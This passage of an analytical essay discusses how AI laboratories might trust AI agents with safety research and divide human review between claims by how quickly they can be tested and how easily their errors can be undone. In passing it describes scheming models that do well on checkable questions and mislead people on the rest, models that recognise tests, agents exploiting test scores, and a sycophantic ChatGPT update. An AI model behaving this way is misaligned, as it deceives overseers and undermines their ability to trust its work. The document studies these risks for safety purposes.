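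The main uncertainty is whether skill at judging questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. Carlsmith's experiments could show this transfer from physics to philosophy, or from easy problems to hard ones, and each success would make the next step more believable. They would be much weaker evidence about a scheming model, which could do well on every question people can check and mislead them on the rest. Carlsmith acknowledges this and treats detecting schemers as a separate problem that has to be solved first or at the same time.

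Methods for testing self-driving vehicles and other machines offer a narrower reason for hope. Engineers already measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and they search systematically for ones they missed. Laboratories could do the same for AI agents, which would replace part of a vague judgement with a measurement. These methods would help least where the system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

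### Why people would still have to make the argument

Some safety researchers doubt that experiments can relieve people of the hardest part of the work, which is showing that a method is safe. Suppose agents invent a new way of training models, and people decide whether to trust it by running tests that they designed themselves. People still need an argument that a method which passes these tests is safe, and they would have needed much the same argument for a method they had invented.

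Agents could instead supply the argument too, along with new kinds of experiments to support it. People would then have to check the agents' reasoning, which may be harder than checking a result. Evidence that a model is unsafe needs checking as well. For example, an agent might find a strange prompt that makes a mostly well-behaved model do something terrible. Before rejecting the model, somebody has to decide whether the prompt could plausibly occur in real use or only shows that sufficiently odd instructions can break almost any model.

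This is an argument for planning the human work in advance, and its supporters accept that automation could still make research much faster. They also suggest asking whether a simpler arrangement would do. If people have good reason to believe that one model can find another's bad behaviour whenever it exists, a laboratory could train a model to do that instead of having agents design an entire testing programme that people then struggle to understand.

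### The case for handing over early

The strongest case for relying on AI judgement starts with how weak the alternatives are. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as models improve, people will find it harder both to keep control of them and to do without them. At some point a laboratory may have to let AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research thinks this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

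Less capable systems are less likely to be scheming, easier for people to oversee and less able to take over if something goes wrong. Systems no cleverer than top human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as people.

These systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because if they are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make the next generation more so, and the improvement will continue. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. The systems would continue to let people correct them and make long-term decisions, such as how to govern the Earth. Redwood Research estimates a more than 90% chance that the systems would manage the risks if they had a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats.

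The 90% estimate is best read as one well-informed guess, because it depends heavily on the good start. Redwood Research mostly assumes that somebody else has already made sure that the first systems aren't scheming and that tests of their behaviour aren't misleading, which are the hardest parts of an overall safety assessment. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. It also says that a rushed handover would be very risky and that more time would be much better. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems build their own successors.

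Others who favour handing safety research over to AI agents suggest it would be justified if the agents were better than the people they replace at everything the remaining work requires, and at least as trustworthy. A laboratory could test ability by working with the agents for several months, or by removing a year of safety research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model can rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, but agents could meet this standard without being flawless, because people also make mistakes and seek their colleagues' approval.

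Comparing one agent with one person makes the standard look easier to meet than it is. Researchers have different weaknesses, and some will object when others are wrong, but a thousand copies of one model may all have the same weakness. A laboratory would have to compare its whole group of agents with its whole staff, which again requires knowing how correlated the agents' errors are.

A laboratory may also hand over control to AI without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do as much work as 5,000 people on eight-hour days. A person who approves the results at that speed isn't really reviewing them, whatever the company's policy is. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic intend something close to this, with people eventually only reading experimental results and reports written by AI. Piper calls for regulation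 of the companies.

Redwood Research describes a gradual handover, called partial deference, in which people trust AI systems with some tasks and keep others, such as strategy, until they have more reason to trust later systems. This fits the uneven evidence better than a single decision would, because a laboratory may have good grounds for letting an agent choose its own experiments on prompt injection but none for letting it decide whether its successor is safe.

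### Whether people will simply distrust weak evidence

Some critics think Bowkis and colleagues worry about the wrong failure. They expect people who know that AI research is unreliable to give it less weight, as they do with reports from a contractor they don't fully trust. A laboratory might then learn no more from millions of AI-written papers than from thousands of human ones. It would make slower progress than it had hoped, but it wouldn't become dangerously overconfident.

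This is probably right about some readers, and it reduces the danger, but discounting each paper doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose a cautious manager in the earlier example reduces the odds of scheming by only 10% for each favourable paper, when the papers would justify halving them. After ten papers, the manager puts the chance of scheming at 8%, which is more cautious than the correct 2.5%. After a hundred, the manager's estimate is below 1 in 100,000, while the correct one has hardly changed. Agents can easily produce another ninety papers. To be safe, the manager would have to limit the total weight given to the papers, and the right limit depends on what they have in common.

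Distrusting the findings also leaves people close to what they already believed. That is safe if they think the new model is probably dangerous, but an executive who is already confident that the model is fine can discount every paper, good or bad, and release it anyway.

Critics and supporters agree that making weak evidence easier to judge would help. Each automated study could come with a plain statement of what it set out to test, a script that repeats it, and a list of the datasets and assumptions it shares with other studies. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, people could see at once which results to set aside. One researcher has built similar prototypes but hasn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt. The list would also miss any connections that nobody had recorded.

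### Whether small steps make the decision reversible

If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, using the next one may seem low-risk. The older model can understand most of what its successor does. The new model is less capable than the older one for much of its training, so the older one can supervise it while its habits are forming. If something goes wrong, the laboratory can return to the older model, which is nearly as good.

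Small steps between models make each assessment easier, because evidence about one model applies better to the next when the two are similar. But some important properties may still change quickly. A model that is only modestly better overall could have gained the ability to recognise tests, which would undermine much of the evidence at once.

A long run of uneventful replacements doesn't prove much either. Suppose one new model in five would be scheming, independently of the others, and there is again a 10% chance that the tests can't detect it. Ten models in a row would all pass about 11% of the time if the tests work, and every time if they don't. After ten passes, the chance that the tests don't work has therefore risen from 10% to about 50%. Scheming may instead be much rarer than one in five, but the laboratory can't tell from the passes alone which explanation is true. It would learn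 more by deliberately training a model to scheme and seeing whether the tests catch it, although such a model may be easier to catch than one that began scheming without being trained to.

A laboratory can go back only if somebody discovers the problem, and taking small steps doesn't reveal a hidden problem any sooner. If discovery takes a year and a new model arrives every three months, the laboratory will have built about four generations. Each may have learned from its predecessor's data, run on code its predecessor wrote, and passed tests its predecessor helped design. As AISI notes, the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next.

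Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples to improve that model's behaviour. According to Chen and colleagues, this is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the data in the alignment stages of published training pipelines for open models. If so few examples can noticeably improve a model, a similar number of bad ones might harm it, and a later investigator would have to find them among everything else the model had learned from.

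Restoring Agent N would not return the laboratory to where it was when it chose Agent N+1. The laboratory would also have to discard the evidence Agent N+1 had produced, retrain or retire the models that relied on that evidence, and inspect the systems Agent N+1 had been able to change. A laboratory can keep this manageable for a while if it stores each old model, records which results depend on which agent, and compares every new model with a fixed early one as well as with its immediate predecessor to catch a slow decline.

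It can also separate the decision to use Agent N+1 for research from the decision to rely on its work when assessing Agent N+2. Agent N+1 could spend its first months on research that people or older models check independently, with none of its work counting towards that assessment. An error found in that period would waste some research, but the same error could decide which model comes next once Agent N+1 supplies the evidence for assessing Agent N+2.

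## Dividing human review and deployment caution among claims

A laboratory that keeps a new model's work out of the next safety assessment already treats some claims more cautiously than others. To make that distinction across everything its agents produce, it needs rules that people can apply in minutes. The earlier cases suggest what those rules should be, because they failed, or could fail, at different points.

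### The cases side by side

| Case | Test | Detection delay | What people could undo | Who reviewed it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two searches for alignment methods | Automatic scores, usually within hours | Hours, for most methods that did not work | Nearly everything, because nobody depended on the small models | AI monitors, then the researchers | Some agents exploited the tests, and the check on general ability could miss a moderate loss |
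| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | User trials and conversations with experts, but no test for sycophancy | Two days for the flattery, much longer for subtler harm | The model, within a day, but not what users had done on its advice | OpenAI's testers, some of whom had doubts | The trial rewarded the same thing as the training, and OpenAI overrode the doubts |
| Graders that could read models' reasoning | Quick for the exposure, slow for its effects | At least until training ended; the effects are still uncertain | The faulty code, but perhaps not what later models learned | Company staff and Redwood Research | Nobody ran the quick check in time |
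| The TAR safeguard for open models | Simulated attacks, within days | Four months | Nothing, once a developer has published the weights | Other researchers | The first tests covered too few attacks |
| The belief that single neurons mostly mix unrelated concepts | Many quick experiments, none of them decisive | Several years | Nearly everything except the lost research time | Other interpretability researchers | Perhaps nobody checked an influential early example |
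| A safety assessment of the next AI researcher | None that is both direct and safe | Unknown | Little, once later models depend on it | Laboratory staff, helped by the previous model | No known failure so far, but much of the evidence could share one false assumption |

In two of these cases, somebody could have run a quick test beforehand but didn't. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy, and both companies could have checked what their graders were reading. If Cammarata is right about the 2019 car example, the neuron case is a third. Missing tests are easier to spot afterwards, and six cases can't show how common the problem is. Still, reviewers would do well to ask which quick tests are missing before they judge the evidence.

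A claim may also need more than one detection delay, as in the ChatGPT row. People should sort a claim by the slowest serious harm they can foresee.

### A rule for each kind of claim

When a claim is quick to test and its errors are easy to undo, agents can act on the test result immediately, and people can check a random sample afterwards. Most of the methods in Anthropic's searches met both conditions. A reviewer who finds a false claim in the sample should recheck the other claims that relied on the same test, since one faulty benchmark can affect hundreds of results.

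If a claim is quick to test but the action based on it is permanent, the test has to come first. The reviewer confirms that somebody has run the test, that it covers the harm people worry about, and that the team decided in advance what result would stop them. For instance, before a laboratory publishes a file that should contain no held-out questions, a reviewer can check that the search would also have found reworded ones. The claim must also be no broader than what the test covers, so a promise that a published model's safeguard will last belongs with the claims that are slow to test.

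A claim that is slow to test but whose errors are easy to undo needs a review date and a record of what depends on it. The team can start using the claim immediately, and the review date is there so that somebody tests it even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes a way to keep such records. A researcher takes on what the paper calls "verification debt" by using an unchecked claim to support another claim or a decision, but an unchecked idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as speculation.

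Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that each project keep a map of its questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, with arrows showing which depend on which. Each entry would record whether a person or an AI system proposed it, whether anybody has checked it, and when the next check is due. If an assumption fails, everything that depends on it goes back to review. Before an important decision, a named person must either complete the outstanding checks or explicitly accept going ahead without them. The proposal comes from a commentary, not an experiment, and the map would miss any links that people and agents forgot to record.

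When a claim is slow to test and an error would do permanent harm, the default should be to wait or to act only on a small scale. Rereading the same evidence adds little, so reviewers should spend most of their time looking for shared assumptions, devising new tests and limiting the damage an error could do. A laboratory that waits needs to say which test it is waiting for. If waiting could also cause permanent harm, limited use may be safer than none.

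### Forty hours for a hundred claims

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 100 claims in a week and its reviewers have 40 hours to review them. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a laboratory that runs many small experiments and makes few big decisions.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Review hours | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to test, easy to undo | 80 | 8 | Spend an hour on each of eight claims chosen at random |
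| Quick to test, hard to undo | 12 | 12 | Spend an hour on each, after the test and before the act |
| Slow to test, easy to undo | 6 | 6 | Spend an hour on each, setting a review date and recording what depends on it |
| Slow to test, hard to undo | 2 | 14 | Spend seven hours on each, looking for shared assumptions, new tests and limits on use |

Dividing review time equally would give each claim 24 minutes. The two most serious claims would get 48 minutes in total instead of 14 hours, and reviewers would spend 32 of their 40 hours on claims whose errors do little lasting harm.

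The laboratory probably gets the most dependable benefit from the 12 hours it spends on claims that are quick to test but lead to permanent decisions. At this rate, it makes 624 such decisions a year. If 5% of the claims are false, and testing and review together catch 80% of those, the laboratory avoids about 25 permanent mistakes a year.

The six hours spent on slow but reversible claims shorten the detection delay without making any of the claims more likely to be true. A mistaken claim that might have gone unnoticed for a year is tested after, say, three months. The hours also make the eventual correction easier, because somebody already knows which results to redo.

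A reviewer with seven hours for each slow and permanent claim might spend two tracing the assumptions behind the evidence, three designing a test that could prove the claim wrong, and two working out how to limit the decision. Little of this time should go to rereading, which helped far less than limiting the decision in the earlier example about reduced monitoring.

Some weeks will bring more than 14 hard-to-undo claims. If reviewers rush to finish them all, their checks become less reliable just when the laboratory is making the most permanent decisions. The extra claims should wait until the following week, so that the laboratory makes only as many permanent decisions as reviewers can check properly.

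### What the random audits are for

The eight hours of auditing catch few errors directly. They mainly give the laboratory an estimate of how often its agents are wrong. If 10% of the 80 quick, reversible claims are false, eight are false each week, and a sample of eight will usually contain one or none of them. The laboratory lets the rest through because they are easy to correct.

A laboratory learns very little from one week of audits. Even if all eight audited claims turn out to be true, the error rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 12 weeks without an error, that limit falls to about 3%. The laboratory could then reasonably move some of the audit hours elsewhere, and move them back when it starts using a new model.

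The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many claims people audit. If the agents produced 8,000 quick claims a week instead of 80, eight audits would measure the error rate about as well, although many more false claims would get through. People can therefore keep estimating the error rate as automation grows, even when there are too many claims to read.

The sample has to be random, because reviewers who check only suspicious-looking claims learn how often those claims are wrong and nothing about the rest. The estimated error rate matters because both people and AI systems decide how carefully to check partly by how many errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked either nothing or everything in almost every review. It switched between the two close to the point where checking became worthwhile under the costs given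 in its instructions. If a reviewer like that were given an error rate that was far too low, it could stop checking altogether. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

Auditors also miss errors, and a laboratory can estimate how many by planting known mistakes in analyses it has already verified. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests mistakes such as a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data leaked into the training data. If auditors find only half of the planted errors and judge 5 of 96 ordinary claims to be false, the true error rate is probably nearer 10% than 5%. This correction works only for the kinds of error that the laboratory planted.

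### How well human review works

An hour of review is useful only if the reviewer can disagree with the agent. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary evidence, makes this harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

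Somebody auditing agents' research after weeks of sound results is in a similar position, but the effect isn't always so large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public on an identification task, and reports automation bias of 9.0% in one and 3.9% in the other. The two experiments measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One simple precaution is to have reviewers write down what they expect before they see the agent's conclusion.

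Requiring somebody to approve each result does not guarantee that anyone checks it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for literature reviews that made people complete checkpoints before accepting its output. The 63 participants rated the system well, but the study concludes that checkpoints alone do not ensure verification. The sessions were short and relied on self-reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, argues more broadly that human oversight is another test whose reliability must be measured, and warns that an unmeasured checkpoint can make an unchecked result look human-verified.

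#### Checkpoints in automated research

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, provide some of the most direct evidence that well-placed checkpoints help. They had AI agents carry out 200 studies in social science and health using four datasets. In half of the runs, the agents worked from question to paper on their own. In the other half, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper. Three experts who did not know which system had produced each study found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the others.

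That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the fixed code, so the researchers did 80 more runs. With the fixed code in place, 4 of 20 runs failed when people approved the key steps, compared with 7 of 20 when they didn't. Without the fixed code, the numbers were 9 and 14. Human approval helped in both comparisons, but with so few runs the size of the benefit is uncertain.

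Zhu and colleagues also counted a run as a success if the person spotted a serious flaw and refused to publish, so some of the improvement came from people stopping bad papers, and the agents' own work may have improved less. The purpose of reviewing permanent decisions is to stop bad ones. Even so, 35% of the supervised runs did not make a credible case about cause and effect, the hardest of the three standards the experts applied.

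Human review at a few important points can work better than review at every step. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compares seven levels of human involvement on ten research topics. When people advised the system at a few important points, 7 of its 8 valid papers reached the acceptance score, compared with 5 of 10 when they approved every step and 2 of 8 when nobody was involved. The paper's explanation is that approvals at unimportant steps added noise without information. Ten topics are too few to settle the matter, and the paper gives inconsistent counts of how often people stepped in.

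One of its examples shows what a person can add to an automatic test. An unsupervised run was meant to compare eight ways of choosing a statistical model, but all eight showed zero bias. The resulting paper still passed an automatic check, which correctly confirmed that every number came from a real measurement. In the supervised run, a person had asked the system to make sure the methods gave different results.

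#### Choosing what people should look at

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a judgement people should make themselves. The researchers divided the review of about 3,400 machine-learning papers into ten aspects, such as originality and rigour. An AI system assessed all ten, and a statistical model then predicted each paper's average review score from the AI assessments and some human ones. With 20–30% of the human assessments, the predictions were about as good as with full human review.

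The best aspects for people to assess were those that strongly affected the final score and that the AI assessments left uncertain. Choosing the aspects on which people and AI were likely to disagree most worked less well, because a large disagreement may make little difference to the decision. This supports sorting claims by their consequences as well as by how doubtful they look.

The experiment differs from real review because another AI system extracted the human assessments from complete reviews that people had already written, so no reviewer actually assessed only two or three aspects. The target was the reviewers' average score, so Tan and colleagues measured how well a few human judgements can reproduce a full human review, which may itself have been wrong.

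AI reviewers can do some of the first reading. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If this holds for alignment research, human reviewers should concentrate on what a paper leaves out. The earlier cases also involved omissions, because researchers had not run tests that required few resources.

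Litvak did not measure false alarms. Combining several systems could produce many, and if each takes ten minutes to dismiss, six would use up the hour allotted to a quick claim.

### Epistemic triage

The best-known term for this kind of sorting is "epistemic triage", from the 2026 proposal *The Verification Bottleneck*. The proposal uses prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims people should verify first. It also gives each claim a status based on how deeply someone has checked it, and sets conditions for raising or lowering that status.

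These tools mainly help find claims that are surprising or likely to be false. None of the three measures how much harm a mistake would do. Reviewers who rely on them could check an odd result that nobody uses and skip a routine-looking one that a release depends on. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a related method, in which people first review claims for which automatic checking tools give conflicting or inconclusive results. It acknowledges that a claim will appear sound if every tool makes the same error on it.

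These signals are still useful for ranking claims with similar consequences. A laboratory could spend a few extra hours each week reviewing the quick, reversible claims that look most suspicious. It would need to keep those results separate from the random audits, because combining them would inflate the estimated error rate.

### Provisional approval of medicines

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition before anyone has fully tested the claim that it benefits patients. It can grant this accelerated approval if the drug affects a proxy, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

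Early access had given cancer patients an estimated 263,000 additional years of life by 2022, according to a figure cited in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). But it becomes a problem when the confirmation is late or fails.

The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The first trial, of 463 women, had found fewer births before 37 weeks but was not designed to show whether babies were healthier (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The results of the confirmatory trial came out in 2019, three years after the company was due to finish it. Among 1,708 women, 23.1% of those who took Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 21.9% of those who took a placebo. The trial also found no significant difference in the babies' health.

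Makena stayed on sale for almost four more years. In 2019, an advisory committee voted only 9–7 to withdraw it. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. A second committee then voted 14–1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. The FDA noted then that some of the drug was already in distribution.

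The detection delay was therefore about eight years, and acting on the discovery took nearly four more. The earlier model of a single claim left out this second delay. At a laboratory, the team that built on a method may also have reasons to dispute an unfavorable result, and everyone can keep using the method while the dispute continues.

Makena was an unusually slow case, but delays are common. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 166 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had become full approvals, 18% had been withdrawn and 20% were still pending. The withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight approvals with a failed confirmatory trial.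 The FDA withdrew only one of them for that reason, more than 11 years after approving it, and gave three others full approval because different trials succeeded.

Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up full approval. Among the cancer treatments that gained full approval, the median wait was 2.8 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they have more confidence in, so an early start may not explain the whole difference. Since 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a trial be under way before accelerated approval and to use a faster withdrawal process. Companies must also report their progress every 180 days.

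A laboratory could adopt a stricter version of accelerated approval for claims that are slow to test but whose use can be reversed. It would start the confirming test before relying on the claim, and permission to use the claim would end on the review date unless somebody renewed it. Anyone who wanted to keep using the claim would have to produce the evidence, whereas with Makena the FDA had to make the case for withdrawing approval.

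Automatic expiry will sometimes interrupt sound work. Makena's manufacturer pointed to a combined analysis of several trials that suggested a benefit in some high-risk pregnancies. But if the claim is reversible, the laboratory can resume using it when better evidence arrives.

Medicine also shows why this arrangement doesn't suit permanent decisions. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but that doesn't undo the doses patients have already taken. The programme accepts that risk only for serious conditions with few other treatments. A laboratory would need a similarly strong reason to take an irreversible step based on a claim that is slow to test.

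### Safety frameworks and outside audits

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to using both testability and reversibility to sort risks. OpenAI formally tracks a type of risk only if, among other conditions, it can measure the relevant ability and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Other risks can go on a list for further research.

This is a reasonable way to set thresholds, which need something to measure. It would be a poor way to divide review hours, because a danger that is hard to measure and impossible to reverse would get less formal attention than one that is easy to measure. The framework also sorts types of risk, so a laboratory would still need to sort the individual findings it uses to judge those risks.

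Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) focus more on automated research itself in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They warn that it could compromise AI development in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert", a fair description of slow and irreversible errors. They recommend that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and not let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. These recommendations support giving the most serious claims the deepest review, but they don't cover how to divide the remaining review time.

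Outside audits of AI developers are due to start in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether auditors will consider testability or reversibility. They could check both without settling any scientific dispute. For permanent decisions, an auditor could compare the date of each test with the date the company acted. For decisions that a company calls reversible, the auditor could pick a few at random and ask to see them rolled back.

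### When the sorting itself is wrong

Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is testable or reversible. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) similarly argues that even widely accepted signals AI reviewers use to judge research, such as whether a result replicates, depend on disputable assumptions about what good science is. Hullman recommends that developers of review tools state those assumptions openly and treat the tools as policies that people can contest.

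Before calling a claim quick to test, a team should have to name the test, who will run it, and what result would prove the claim wrong. Reviewers can judge reversibility by looking at the action based on the claim instead of the claim itself. Publishing something, giving a system new access, or training a successor on the output should count as hard to undo unless somebody shows otherwise.

When two people still disagree, the more cautious label is usually better, because missing a permanent mistake can do far more harm than spending hours on needless review. But if the laboratory moved just a tenth of its 80 quick, reversible claims into the group that needs an hour each, it would need another eight hours, a fifth of the week's total.

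#### Labels that avoid review

A developer in a hurry has a reason to call a decision reversible. This fits the economic theory Hullman draws on, which predicts that rewarding a measurable signal shifts effort towards it and away from whatever nobody measures. Agents that learn which labels speed up their work could do the same.

Random audits can reveal a habit of mislabelling. If 4 of the 80 claims each week should have had a stricter label, a random sample of eight has a 35% chance of including at least one of them. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 82%. But a single mislabelled claim has a 10% chance of being sampled, so audits would probably miss one disastrous label. To catch such errors, someone who gains nothing from a fast decision should check every "reversible" label that involves users, model weights or access to important systems.

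Claims of reversibility are often testable themselves. A team that says it can restore the old model within an hour can practise doing so. A rehearsal may expose missing backups or an old version that no longer works, but it won't show whether people could repair the harm to users.

#### The pressure to keep up

Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing most of their software research to AI agents. The same pressure makes every delay a disadvantage, but the rules here slow down little of the work. In the example week, agents can act immediately on 86 of the 100 claims, and another 12 wait only for a quick test and an hour of review.

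The last two claims are the difficult ones because they may well concern the release of the next model, where a delay hurts a company most. A company can make it easier to hold back by deciding, before it faces a deadline, what evidence it will require. Even so, if it expects its rivals to go ahead, it may decide that waiting achieves nothing. Solving that problem requires agreements between companies or rules that bind all of them, however review hours are divided.

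#### Small errors that add up

Reversible errors can also accumulate. If 10% of the quick, reversible claims are false and reviewers catch every false claim they sample, about seven still get through each week, or more than 350 in a year. Most will do no harm, because researchers soon drop ideas that lead nowhere. But some may end up in shared datasets, benchmarks or code, where they affect work that nobody connects with the original claim.

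Correcting such an error gets harder as more work depends on it. A laboratory could therefore require review of any claim once a set number of other results, such as ten, rely on it. The record of dependencies would also reveal circular support, in which several claims appear to confirm one another but all rest on the same unchecked source. Celik and Al-Hashimi urge particular caution about this pattern.

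The danger is greatest when a permanent decision rests on many claims that each received only light review. Suppose a safety assessment relies on 20 claims that were quick to test and easy to reverse, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is only about 12%. Light review was reasonable when each claim guided a single experiment. Before using the claims in the assessment, the laboratory would have to sort all 20 again by the consequences of a wrong assessment.
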